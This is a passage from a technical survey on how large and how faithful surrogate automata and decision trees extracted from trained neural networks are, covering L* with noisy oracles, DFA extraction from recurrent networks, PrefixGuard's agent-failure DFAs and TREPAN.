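Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, so the measure doesn't depend on the format. Rao proves that any surrogate substantially simpler than the network must differ from it on at least one input. Otherwise, the surrogate's program would compute the network's function and be shorter than the shortest program that does. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because one disagreement in a trillion inputs would satisfy it, and the shortest program can be much shorter than the network's list of weights.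 For example, a network with a million weights that has learned to compute exactly whether *y* exceeds *x* has a one-line surrogate with perfect fidelity.

### When a bounded tree is enough

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tree of one fixed depth is sometimes enough for any level of accuracy, which seems to contradict the pattern that higher fidelity requires a larger tree. The paper considers a classifier with two possible outputs and a fixed set of tests that a tree may use. The classifier is *approximable* if, for every distribution of inputs and every error ε above zero, some finite tree has an error of at most ε. It is *interpretable* if, in addition, a single function of ε limits the tree's depth for every distribution, at least when ε is small enough. It is *uniformly interpretable* if that limit holds for every ε.

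Their main theorem applies to sets of tests with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of tests is. Single-feature and slanted splits both qualify. For any classifier, exactly one of three cases holds:

1. The classifier isn't approximable.
2. It is approximable, but no function of ε limits the depth for all distributions.
3. There is a constant κ such that trees of depth at most κ reach any accuracy under any distribution.

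No case lies between the second and third. If any function of ε alone bounds the required depth, however fast that function grows, then a constant also bounds it.

The proof starts by supposing that, for some depth *d*, every distribution has a tree of that depth that is more accurate than random guessing by a fixed margin. On any finite set of inputs, the majority vote of some weighted mixture of such trees is then correct on every input. A fixed number *r* of trees drawn from the mixture is enough to keep the majority correct. These can be combined into one tree of depth at most *rd* by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on. Neither *r* nor *d* depends on ε, and the result extends to the full distribution if the sample of inputs is large enough. If no such *d* exists, Bressan and colleagues mix ever harder distributions into a single one on which the trees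 must exceed any proposed limit on depth.

With single-feature tests, the diagonal belongs to the second case. The depth in the earlier table rises slowly only because the inputs are spread evenly over the square. If they all lie in a very narrow band around the diagonal, the fidelity of the 50-leaf tree falls from 99% to little more than 50%, and the narrower the band, the more leaves a good tree needs. A refinement loop collects inputs like these, since every counterexample to a staircase lies close to the diagonal. With slanted tests, the same network belongs to the third case, with a depth of one.

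Broadly, the third case holds when a finite number of tests, or limits of such tests, can describe the region where the classifier outputs 1. For single-feature tests, this region can be any finite collection of boxes. For slanted tests, it can be any finite collection of flat-sided regions, and Aytekin's conversion shows that every ReLU classifier has this form. The depth limit for a ReLU classifier is at most the number of hidden neurons plus one, for the final test.

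A gap in the data can also allow a finite surrogate to be exact. Bressan and colleagues use the example of a disk, which no fixed number of straight cuts can separate from its surroundings under every distribution. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, a polygon drawn through the ring separates the two perfectly. For a ring 1% as wide as the disk's radius, 23 sides are enough. Similarly, if *x* and *y* always differ by at least 0.01, a staircase with 100 leaves reproduces the diagonal without error, so a refinement loop could finish.

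The constant κ can be large. Parity on 20 bits belongs to the third case with κ = 20, and a tree of that depth can have a million leaves. On a real computer, every network with a fixed number of inputs belongs to the third case, because it can receive only finitely many distinct inputs. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the tree, a problem Bressan and colleagues set aside. Vidal and Ferry note that building a measure of simplicity into training leads to NP-hard problems, so a small faithful tree may exist without any practical method of finding it.

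## Experiments with planted errors: when more states bring less fidelity

Even when a small faithful surrogate exists, the refinement loop can build a larger one that is less faithful. Khmelnitsky and colleagues showed this by planting errors in devices whose correct behaviour they knew. When they corrupted 1% of the answers of a small DFA, L* returned a DFA that disagreed with the corrupted device on about 13% of strings, while the original DFA disagreed with it on only 1%.

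### The set-up

Each original DFA had roughly 10 to 50 states and 3 to 20 symbols, and every transition led to a randomly chosen state. The corrupted device took the place of the trained network. There were three kinds of corruption:

- **Flipped answers.** For each string, the device gives the opposite of the original's answer with a small probability *p*.
- **Altered letters.** The device replaces each symbol with a different one with probability *p*, and the original DFA then reads the altered string.
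- **An added counter.** Each symbol adds a fixed whole number to a running total. The device accepts everything the original accepts, plus every string whose total ends at zero or below.

The errors were persistent, so the device always gave the same answer to the same string and the learner couldn't correct an error by asking again.

The learner was a version of L* that adds one state per round and searches for counterexamples by sampling random strings, which averaged 99 symbols in length. Khmelnitsky and colleagues stopped each run after 250 rounds. In trial runs, the distance between the learned DFA and the original had levelled off by then, apart from rare peaks.

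### Flipped answers and altered letters

The figures below are averages over 50 original DFAs and give the share of strings on which two machines disagree.

| Answers flipped | Original and device | Learned DFA and device | Learned DFA and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.006% |

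L* filters out most of the planted errors when the error rate is below a threshold between 0.15% and 0.25%, and at 0.1% it recovers the original almost exactly. Above that threshold, the learned DFA is further from the original than the corrupted device is.

The original is also at least as faithful to the device as the learned DFA in every row, although the difference almost disappears at the bottom of the table. The extra states therefore never improved average fidelity. In the 2024 journal version, where the originals had 20 to 60 states, Khmelnitsky and colleagues report that the learned DFAs averaged about 183 states when 1% of answers were flipped and 67 when 0.1% were flipped. At the higher rate, the average learned DFA was about three times the size of the largest originals.

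Altered letters gave a similar pattern. In one group of runs, the original DFA disagreed with the device on an average of 0.9% of strings, and the learned DFA on 6.1%. In another group, the averages were 0.12% and 0.15%, and the learned DFA was again very close to the original. Even rare alterations can cause trouble when strings are long, because altering one letter in 10,000 affects about 1% of the strings.

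### How one wrong answer spreads

A few wrong answers may do so much damage because of how L* builds transitions. It uses the device's answers on a single prefix and a few suffixes to choose where each transition leads. One wrong answer about a single string can send a transition to the wrong state, or make L* create a new state for it, and every string that uses the transition then follows the wrong path.

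A DFA with 30 states and 10 symbols has 300 transitions. If a random string of 99 symbols is equally likely to use any of them at each step, it has a 28% chance of using a given transition at least once. If that transition is wrong, many of the strings that use it will still get the right output, since there are only two outputs and paths can rejoin, but the error affects many strings besides the one that caused it.

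The same thing happened with the invented network that should accept multiples of 4. Its only error was at length 6, but the five-state hypothesis was also wrong at lengths 10, 14, 18 and so on.

Later counterexamples can repair this kind of damage as long as most of them reveal real mistakes in the hypothesis. That becomes less likely as the hypothesis improves. When the hypothesis disagrees with the original on only 1% of strings, and the device has flipped another 1%, about half of all counterexamples are planted errors. If the hypothesis improves further, the search finds more planted errors than real mistakes, and patching a planted error can introduce new mistakes elsewhere.

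### Errors that follow a rule

The counter's errors produced different results because they follow a rule that L* can partly learn. Khmelnitsky and colleagues grouped these runs by how much the counter changed the original's behaviour.

| Original and device | Learned DFA and device | Learned DFA and original |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24% | 2.05% | 2.59% |
| 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.40% |
| 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.21% |
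| 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| 0.025% | 0.021% | 0.035% |

At every level, the learned DFA was closer to the corrupted device than to the original. Khmelnitsky and colleagues count this as a failure because they wanted to recover the original. For someone inspecting a network, it would be partly a success, since a surrogate should reveal rules the network has learned by mistake. In the last three rows, the learned DFA also had 15% to 19% fewer disagreements with the device than the original did. So extra states can improve fidelity when the errors have a pattern, though here the improvement was small.

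Khmelnitsky and colleagues conjecture that L* resists random errors, if they are few enough, because such errors have no structure to learn. They support this with a proof that, when a device flips each answer at random with probability *p*, the chance that some computer program lists exactly the strings it accepts is zero. For any fixed set of strings, the chance that the device agrees with it on the first *n* strings is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> when *p* is below one half, and this shrinks to zero as *n* grows. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, so the chances for all of them still add up to zero. A DFA is a simple kind of program, so the chance that any DFA matches the device is also zero, and an unlimited search would keep finding counterexamples.

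A trained network is a program, so its errors always have structure in this sense. But the structure may be far too intricate for a DFA of readable size, and L* might then handle the errors much as it handles random ones. The study can't show which case is more typical, because it used random DFAs and random strings, not trained networks. The journal version leaves recurrent networks to future work.

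The threshold also depends on string length. With 0.25% of answers flipped and strings averaging 19 symbols, L* learned a DFA that was closer to the original than the device was, but it failed to do so when strings averaged 99 symbols. With 0.15% flipped, it succeeded at an average of 99 symbols and failed at 199. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that very long strings lead to overfitting. This fits the earlier bound, since longer exceptions can add more states.

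### When to stop

The usual stopping rule ends the loop when a random sample contains no counterexample. With the settings in these experiments, the first sample has about 1,200 strings and later ones have more. If the device flips 1% of answers, about 12 answers in the first sample are wrong, so L* would almost certainly reject even a perfect copy of the original DFA and start patching it.

A rule based on the rate of disagreement would avoid some of this. Khmelnitsky and colleagues proposed stopping once the distance has fallen and then levelled off, which they expected to give smaller DFAs that might also be closer to the original. In the journal version, they tested the related idea of returning a DFA saved earlier in the run. This reduced the size by about a third when there were few errors, but hardly at all when 1% of answers were flipped. Looser thresholds for choosing the saved DFA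 reduced the size further but made it less accurate.

Early stopping can only return a DFA that the learner has already built. At 1%, the runs apparently contained few small DFAs worth going back to, just as L* never produced the four-state DFA for the invented network. Saving each hypothesis during refinement and testing it on fresh strings is still worthwhile, because the last and largest one may not be the most faithful.

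### Learners that tolerate errors

The failure at 1% comes from L*, not from the task itself. In *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, Ron and Rubinfeld (1995) had already given an efficient algorithm that learns a DFA to any desired precision despite persistent random errors, at any error rate below one half. It uses the DFA's structure to correct most of the wrong answers, and its guarantee applies when all strings are equally likely.

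If errors change from one attempt to the next, a learner can repeat each query and take the majority answer. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of repeats by storing all observations outside the learner. When two observations conflict, the method discards one and rebuilds the hypothesis from the rest. The method learned the correct model in 95.5% of the paper's experiments, compared with 79.5% for the standard approach. But a network that always gives the same output for the same input never produces a conflict, so this method can't detect its errors.

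Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, deal with persistent errors. Their algorithm, CAPAL, doesn't create a new state because of one differing answer. It compares two prefixes after many suffixes and counts how often the answers differ. If the device gives a wrong answer with probability η, two prefixes that belong to the same state will still differ whenever exactly one of the two answers is wrong, which has probability 2η(1 − η). CAPAL separates the prefixes only if the share of differing answers over *m* suffixes exceeds

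$$2\eta(1-\eta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where α is the accepted risk of separating two prefixes that belong together. The square root allows for chance variation in a small sample, and CAPAL limits how large it can get.

Suppose we apply this test to the invented network, using 20 suffixes of zero to 19 a's, and set η to 1% and α to 5%. The threshold is then 32%. The empty string and aaaa differ after only two of the 20 suffixes, or 10%, so they count as one state. Any two of the prefixes with zero to three a's differ after at least 40% of the suffixes, so they remain separate. The result is the four-state DFA the designers intended, with a fidelity of 99%.

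Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL with a language model answering the membership queries for DFAs of 2 to 50 states. When the model answered directly, it was wrong on 15.6% of queries, and L* recovered 7% of the DFAs exactly, compared with 25% for CAPAL. When the model wrote a short program to answer the queries, the error rate fell to 1.3%, and exact recovery rose to 68% for L* and 93% for CAPAL. An exactly recovered DFA needs no more states than the original, so the errors did not increase the final size of the DFAs that were recovered exactly.

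However, CAPAL assumes that counterexamples come from a checker that has the correct DFA. People who extract a surrogate usually have only the network to check against. In the invented example, the search would return aaaaaa, which the network wrongly accepts, and CAPAL would treat that answer as correct. Its rules would then make the state for lengths 2, 6, 10 and so on accepting, and fidelity would fall from 99% to 76%, although the DFA would gain no states.

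*CEDAR* (2026), which uses CAPAL to turn written instructions for a Minecraft agent into DFAs, similarly warns that incorrect counterexamples from people can steer the learner toward the wrong automaton. The DFAs in its demonstrations are small. "Sleep at night" took eight human counterexamples and produced nine states, while "stay in windswept forest" took four and produced two. Four counterexamples can produce only two states because CAPAL can also use a counterexample to correct whether an existing state accepts, without adding a new one.

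Two other methods produce smaller models by ignoring some distinctions, and neither needs a separate record of correct behaviour. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) converts a trained network into a logic circuit, working backwards from the output and merging states that the later parts of the circuit hardly distinguish on the available data. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) lets the learner leave some strings undecided. In one of its examples, an exact description of a software bug needs 20 states, many of which describe behaviour unrelated to the bug. Both methods require someone to decide which differences matter, and a rare error that affects safety can look just like a harmless one.

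## Automata extracted from trained networks: sizes and fidelities

In 2018, Weiss and colleagues used L* to extract DFAs from trained recurrent networks, in what they believed was the first attempt to apply this kind of learning to such networks. L* recovered some networks exactly, as DFAs with five or ten states. From others with equally good test scores, it extracted DFAs with more than a hundred states and was still finding counterexamples when time ran out.

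### How the search uses hidden states

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each symbol to the next. Weiss and colleagues start with all possible hidden states in a single cluster. They run the network and the proposed DFA side by side, starting with short strings, and record which DFA state matches which cluster.

Besides looking for direct disagreements, the search checks whether any cluster is matched to two different DFA states. L* never proposes redundant states, so the DFA accepts some suffix from one of these states and rejects it from the other. The search appends that suffix to the two strings that reached the states and runs the network on the results, which shows whether the DFA is wrong or the cluster needs splitting.

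Suppose the DFA handles parentheses only to depth 1, and the strings `(` and `((` lead to the same cluster of network states. The DFA is in state "inside" after `(` and "failed" after `((`. Adding a closing parenthesis to each gives `()` and `(()`. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as the DFA does, so the cluster is too coarse and is split. The search can then extend `((` to `(())`, which the network accepts and the DFA rejects.

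The first split cuts the hidden-state space along up to ten dimensions, creating up to 1,024 clusters. Each later split adds one cluster. The search accepts the DFA once it has explored every reachable cluster and found no conflict. But it follows only one hidden state from each cluster, so it can miss disagreements between the DFA and the network.

Extracting automata from hidden states has some theoretical support. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the clustering method to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s. It also cites Casey's 1996 proof that if a recurrent network robustly learns a regular language, it must organise its hidden states to correspond to the target automaton. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the simplest case. If many strings leave the network in the same hidden state, and every further symbol leads to a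 hidden state already seen, a DFA can be read directly from those states.

### Five-state languages and 150-state surrogates

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, such as "no three 0s in a row". The method extracted the correct DFA from each of the seven networks in under two seconds.

They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages. The target DFAs had 5 or 10 states and 3 or 5 symbols, and the networks had 50, 100 or 500 hidden units per layer. Each extraction had a 30-second time limit. In 36 of the 54 runs, the search accepted a DFA identical to the target.

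For three small networks trained on 5-state languages with 5 symbols, the extracted DFAs had 150, 93 and 5 states. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the DFAs agreed with their networks 99.86% of the time on average.

The extra states can have improved fidelity very little on short strings. Weiss and colleagues only used networks that matched their target on at least 99.9% of development strings, which had up to 28 symbols. The 5-state target therefore already matched its network on at least 99.9% of those strings, and adding 88 or 145 states could raise fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points. The gain may have been larger on longer strings, where the networks could have differed more from their targets.

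Larger networks did not give larger surrogates. For the 5-symbol languages, five of the six networks with 50 units per layer produced DFAs of 59 to 150 states, while all six networks with 500 units per layer produced DFAs of 5 states. Four of the runs on the 500-unit networks finished before the time limit. In Casey's terms, the wider networks may have learned their languages more robustly.

The search can also stop too early. In one run it accepted a 2-state DFA for a network trained on a 5-state language, which lowered the average fidelity for that group of three networks to about 93%. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with more clusters when random samples show that the accepted DFA is too simple.

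### Balanced parentheses

The parentheses networks are an example of fidelity rising steadily with automaton size. A DFA for nesting up to depth *d* needs *d* + 2 states. It has one for each number of unclosed parentheses from 0 to *d*, and one for strings that have already failed. The letters scattered among the parentheses add no states because they don't change the depth.

Weiss and colleagues trained two types of recurrent network on this language, a GRU and an LSTM, with strings nested up to depth 11. For the LSTM, every DFA that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, so the formula gives its size:

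| Surrogate of the LSTM | States | Fidelity on the training strings |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 64% |
| Depth 3, counterexamples from random sampling | 5 | 94.19% |
| Depth 8, counterexamples from the hidden-state search | 10 | 99.98% |

The result in the first row follows from the make-up of the training set, in which 64% of the strings were balanced. The depth-8 DFA disagrees with the network on only about nine of the 44,816 training strings, although the set includes deeper nesting. The same DFA would have much lower fidelity on a test set with more deeply nested strings.

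Random sampling took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample, a string of 24 symbols. The hidden-state search found nine counterexamples in about 47 seconds, all made up only of parentheses. L* then worked on the next refinement for the rest of the 400 seconds without finishing it, so the 10-state DFA was just the last one proposed before time ran out. Weiss and colleagues count this network among those that failed to generalise properly, so a more faithful DFA might have needed many more states.

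### Perfect test scores and large DFAs

Three other networks scored 100% on both their training and test sets, yet L* extracted DFAs with over 100 states from each of them.

The "counting" network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, each at least once, with letters scattered among them. A DFA for this language needs seven states, one for before any digit appears, one for each digit reached, and one for failure. L* proposed this DFA after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400 seconds, the DFA had 118 states.

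Many of those states came from the counterexamples that followed. The network wrongly accepted blw11 and drxr11 but correctly rejected dnm11 and bzm11, so its errors depended on the letters in a way that was hard to summarise. Of the 12 counterexamples after aca11, only four were further errors by the network. On the other eight, the network was right and the DFA was wrong, because L* had generalised too far from the errors it had already seen. L* overgeneralised in the same way in the experiments with planted errors.

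The intended seven-state DFA already had 100% fidelity on the training strings, because the network classified all of them correctly. The 118-state DFA also had 100% fidelity on them. Its 111 additional states changed the classification only of strings unlike those in the training set.

A network trained on simple lists in JSON, a data storage format, yielded an even larger DFA. The target needs six states: the start, after the opening bracket, after an item, after a comma, after the closing bracket, and failure. L* reached 441 states in 400 seconds. The network misclassified some strings, including lists with no closing bracket. The 441-state DFA matched the network on every training string and every random string tested, but the six-state target would also have matched the network on every training string.

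The email network's 134-state DFA had the worst combination of size and fidelity, scoring near chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what this network had learned. That may be true of its behaviour on all strings, but a small DFA for the intended format would have matched the network on all 40,000 training strings.

The same extraction can be a poor summary of a network and a useful test of it. The seven-state DFA is the better choice for predicting the counting network's output on ordinary inputs. But the search found an error on the string aca11 within two minutes, although 2,000 test strings had revealed none, and this error shows that the network had not fully learned the rule.

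### Fixed quantization

An older method, published by Omlin and Giles in 1996, divides the range of each hidden value into *q* equal intervals and treats each combination of intervals as a possible state. It doesn't use counterexamples. Their original networks had 8 hidden values, which gives at most 256 combinations when *q* is 2. The smallest networks that Weiss and colleagues tested had 2<sup>50</sup> combinations.

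Weiss and colleagues ran this method for 1,000 seconds on each network. No run produced a complete DFA, and many of the incomplete DFAs had more than 60,000 states. An incomplete DFA lacks some transitions, so it can't read every string. These DFAs could read almost no strings of 1,000 symbols, though they often agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they could read.

In shorter runs of 50 seconds, the partial DFAs had between 359 and 4,598 states. For three LSTMs trained on 5-state languages with 3 symbols, the method produced DFAs of about 3,100 states each. These DFAs could read 27% of the training strings and matched the network on 88% of those. L* extracted DFAs of 5, 5 and 6 states from the same networks in about 3 seconds, with nearly 100% fidelity.

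Here the size comes from the method, because quantization creates separate states for hidden states that lead to the same behaviour. Using too few clusters merges hidden states that lead to different behaviour. Weiss and colleagues also tried k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, setting the number as high as 100. The resulting DFAs only approximated nesting to depth 3 for the parentheses networks, and the DFA for the email network rejected every string.

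### Adding clusters until the fidelity is high enough

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, let the user choose the fidelity. Their surrogate is a probabilistic automaton, in which each transition has a probability. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on the training texts and sort its hidden states into two clusters.
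2. Rewrite each text as the sequence of clusters it visits, followed by the network's label.
3. Arrange the sequences in a tree and merge nodes whose continuations have similar probabilities.
4. Measure the fidelity of the resulting automaton.
5. If it is too low, add one cluster and start again.

One example is a film review that praises "a fine little amuse-bouche". With two clusters, the network's path through the review is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. From the state where this path ends, the automaton reaches "positive" with a probability of 85%, so it outputs "positive".

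Dong and colleagues tested the method on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on IMDB reviews of up to 50 words. They requested 99% fidelity and allowed 400 seconds. On held-out Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the automata matched the LSTM on 93.5% and the GRU on 92.0%. On IMDB, they matched the LSTM on 95.3% and the GRU on 85.5%. An earlier clustering method that keeps only the most frequent transition from each state averaged 64% fidelity on Rotten Tomatoes and 62% on IMDB.

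L* timed out on both text datasets because it has to test every symbol in the alphabet for every state, and here the symbols are words. The Rotten Tomatoes vocabulary alone has 20,995 words. On the Tomita grammars and balanced parentheses, which have small alphabets, L* had an average fidelity about 3 points higher than the probabilistic automata.

In separate runs, Dong and colleagues measured how the automata for the GRUs grew as they added clusters:

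| Clusters | States, Rotten Tomatoes | States, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 46 |
| 6 | 18 | 46 |
| 8 | 12 | 567 |
| 10 | 48 | 1,505 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, fidelity improved consistently but only slightly as the number of clusters rose. On IMDB it sometimes fell, even though the automaton grew to 1,505 states. Dong and colleagues suspect that their merging algorithm failed to find a concise model of such a complicated network.

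The larger automata were better at detecting texts that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Dong and colleagues used them for this on the assumption that the automaton would be less certain about such texts. For the LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes, the detection score rose from 0.57 with two clusters to 0.85 with ten, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores had no clear relationship with fidelity.

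These automata read the network's hidden states rather than the text, so to use one on a new review, a person must first run the network and look up the cluster for each word. The last hidden state also determines the network's output, so part of the automaton's fidelity comes from computation the network has already done. A DFA from L* predicts the output from the original string alone.

### Small automata from recent networks

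In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) also build a tree from recorded runs. They merge nodes that have the same output and whose hidden states point in similar directions. Their automata for the seven Tomita grammars have 1 to 4 states, and all have 100% fidelity.

Slimi and colleagues then replaced the two symbols with ranges of numbers. For example, one network had to reject any sequence with three consecutive numbers between −10 and 0. The automata were the same sizes as before and again matched the networks perfectly. The method needs the numbers to be divided into suitable ranges before it starts. If two sequences fall into the same ranges but get different outputs, the user has to try a finer division. These languages depend only on which of two ranges each number falls into, so they are much easier to summarise than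 a network that responds to exact values.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) extracted small machines from networks that perform arithmetic. Each network controls a device that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. They trained each network on recordings of a hand-designed machine doing the same task. The recordings included every action but not the machine's internal states. The extracted machines had 11 states for binary addition, 32 for binary multiplication, and 15 for a universal program that can run any other program written on the grid.

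Some networks trained on numbers of at most 3 digits could add 5,000-digit numbers. Adding two such numbers made up entirely of nines takes about 50 million steps, and the networks got every step right.

Papazov and colleagues extract a machine by recording the network's hidden states, grouping those within a distance ε of each other, and merging groups until each symbol leads from a group to only one group. If the merging produces a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. In one case, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. For a variant of the network whose internal numbers are probabilities, they instead train it until the probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, then keep the most likely transition.

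Eight proofs show that the extracted machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and Papazov and colleagues checked them. The proofs extend to the network itself only on the assumption that its hidden states never leave the extracted pattern, which the researchers support with tests.

The arithmetic machines can be this small because they store their intermediate results on the grid. Unlike a DFA that counts parentheses, they don't need more states for longer inputs.

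Papazov and colleagues also built incorrect machines for binary addition and multiplication, with 14 and 38 states respectively. These match the correct machines on every input within the training lengths but stop too soon on longer inputs. A surrogate could therefore pass every possible test at the training lengths and still be wrong about longer inputs.

### PrefixGuard and AI agents

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses DFAs to warn that an AI agent is about to fail at a task such as browsing the web or writing software. It assigns each step of the agent's work to one of 16 or 32 learned event types. A GRU reads these events and estimates the risk that the agent will fail within a set number of steps. A DFA reads the same events, and each of its states has its own estimated risk.

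The DFA is built by merging event sequences that have similar failure rates. The merging uses the actual outcomes of past runs, not the GRU's outputs, and there is no search for counterexamples. The states that trigger an alert are then chosen so that the DFA's alerts match the GRU's as closely as possible.

Across 24 combinations of benchmark and warning period, the DFAs had between 5.0 and 32.3 states on average. They retained 90.9% of the GRU's score for ranking steps by their risk of failure. Two models can rank steps equally well and still disagree about many of them, so agreement on alerts is a closer measure of fidelity. The DFAs raised an alert at 71% to 98% of the steps where the GRU did. On three of the four benchmarks, 64% to 88% of the DFAs' alerts were also GRU alerts, compared with 37% to 76% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks.

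Huang and colleagues also varied how strict the merging was, while keeping the GRUs and events the same. The results below are for the SkillsBench benchmark and a warning period of three steps. Alert agreement combines the two percentages above into one score, where 1 is perfect.

| Average states | Alert agreement with the GRU | Score for ranking risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0.862 | 0.506 |
| 13.0 | 0.859 | 0.511 |
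| 17.7 | 0.855 | 0.517 |
| 157.7 | 0.785 | 0.490 |

Multiplying the number of states by almost 16 made the DFA a worse imitation of the GRU. One likely reason is that each state then covered fewer past runs, which made it harder to tell which states should trigger an alert.

The extra states did solve a different problem. Huang and colleagues wanted an alarm that goes off in at most 10% of successful runs. In some small DFAs, more than 10% of successful runs passed through the riskiest state. Any risk threshold low enough for that state to trigger the alarm would have exceeded the limit, so the alarm never went off. Stricter merging reduced the number of SkillsBench DFAs with this problem from 13 to 1.

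States that people add deliberately can be easier to interpret. In one DFA for customer-service tasks, a single state had an estimated risk of 13.8%. Huang and colleagues combined the DFA with a rule that the agent must look something up between any two changes it makes. This split the state into three: "ready" (9.8% risk), "awaiting a read" (15.8%) and "violated" (30.8%). The score for ranking risk rose from 0.457 to 0.510. Each new state has a meaning that a reader can check against the agent's actions.

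### Which figures can be compared

| Network's task | States | Agreement with the network | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses (LSTM) | 10 | 99.98% | Training strings |
| Three 5-state languages | 5, 93 and 150 | 99.86% on average | Random strings of 1,000 symbols |
| Counting | 118 | 100% | Training strings |
| JSON lists | 441 | 100% | Training strings |
| Email addresses | 134 | Near chance | Training strings |
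| 5-state languages, quantization | About 3,100 | 88% of the 27% it could read | Training strings |
| Tomita grammars, merged from runs | 1 to 4 | 100% | Strings of 0s and 1s |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews (GRU) | 5 to 48, in separate runs | 92.0% | Held-out reviews |
| AI agents | 5.0 to 32.3 on average | 71% to 98% of the GRU's alerts | Steps in held-out runs |

The safest comparisons use one network and one set of inputs, as the earlier parentheses and SkillsBench tables do. Fidelity rose with size in the parentheses table and fell with size in the SkillsBench table. The counting, JSON and email figures are also somewhat comparable with each other, because half the strings in each training set were accepted and half were rejected, so a surrogate that always gives the same output would score 50%.

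Fidelity scores on random strings need more careful interpretation. Fewer than one in a million random strings of 11 symbols is a valid JSON list. If a network rejects nearly all the invalid ones, a one-state DFA that rejects everything will have almost perfect fidelity on such random strings.

The surrogates for reviews and AI agents take processed inputs. The review automata need the network's hidden states, and the agent DFAs need the learned event types. Their state counts leave out this processing, which a person can't inspect by reading the automaton. Even for simple languages, the counts can differ by one because Weiss and colleagues include a state for strings that can no longer be accepted, while Slimi and colleagues don't.

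## Trees and rules extracted from trained models: sizes and fidelities

Extracted trees and rule sets range from 3 nodes to more than 16,000 rules. When researchers have measured one model at several sizes, a few dozen nodes or rules usually achieve most of the fidelity, and hundreds or thousands more add only a point or two. Few papers report how a surrogate grew from one round to the next, so most of the evidence is final sizes.

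### TREPAN

A tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the training examples between two branches. The heart-disease data that Craven and Shavlik used covers 303 patients. With nine-tenths of them used for training, a balanced tree has about 17 patients left in each leaf after four levels of splits. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating more inputs and labelling them with the network's outputs, so that it has at least 1,000 inputs at a node before it chooses a split.

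TREPAN builds each "at least *m* of *n*" split by starting with the best test on a single feature and adding conditions one at a time, either leaving *m* unchanged or raising it by one. A node becomes a leaf once sampling gives high confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same output. Growth also stops at 15 internal nodes, the size of a full tree with four levels of questions. Craven and Shavlik included this limit because describing some networks faithfully may require very large trees.

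| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's internal nodes | TREPAN's symbols | C4.5's internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting records | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Promoter DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |

The largest reduction in tree size was on protein-coding DNA. C4.5, which learned directly from the data, produced trees with 155 internal nodes that classified 90.3% of test cases correctly. TREPAN's trees had 10 internal nodes and classified 91.4% correctly.

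The promoter trees disagreed with their networks on one test case in seven, even though their average size was well below the limit. This is possibly because TREPAN generates each feature independently, so its DNA sequences lack the relationships between positions found in real promoters. A leaf that looks pure on generated sequences can therefore be mixed on real ones.

### Drawing new inputs for each leaf

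Bastani and colleagues generate more realistic inputs by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. To split a leaf, their algorithm draws new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, runs the model on them, and finds the split that best separates the outputs. It always splits the leaf that offers the largest improvement and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size.

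An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and throws away those that don't reach a given leaf. If one input in 1,000 reaches the leaf, collecting 1,000 samples for it takes about a million draws. Drawing directly within the leaf avoids this waste, so deep leaves get as many samples as shallow ones.

Bastani and colleagues credit the new samples with greatly reducing overfitting in larger trees, which helps explain why their size–fidelity curves lie above those of born-again trees and of CART, a standard tree-learning program. A size–fidelity curve can therefore flatten because the learner has run out of data, even when a better tree of the same size exists.

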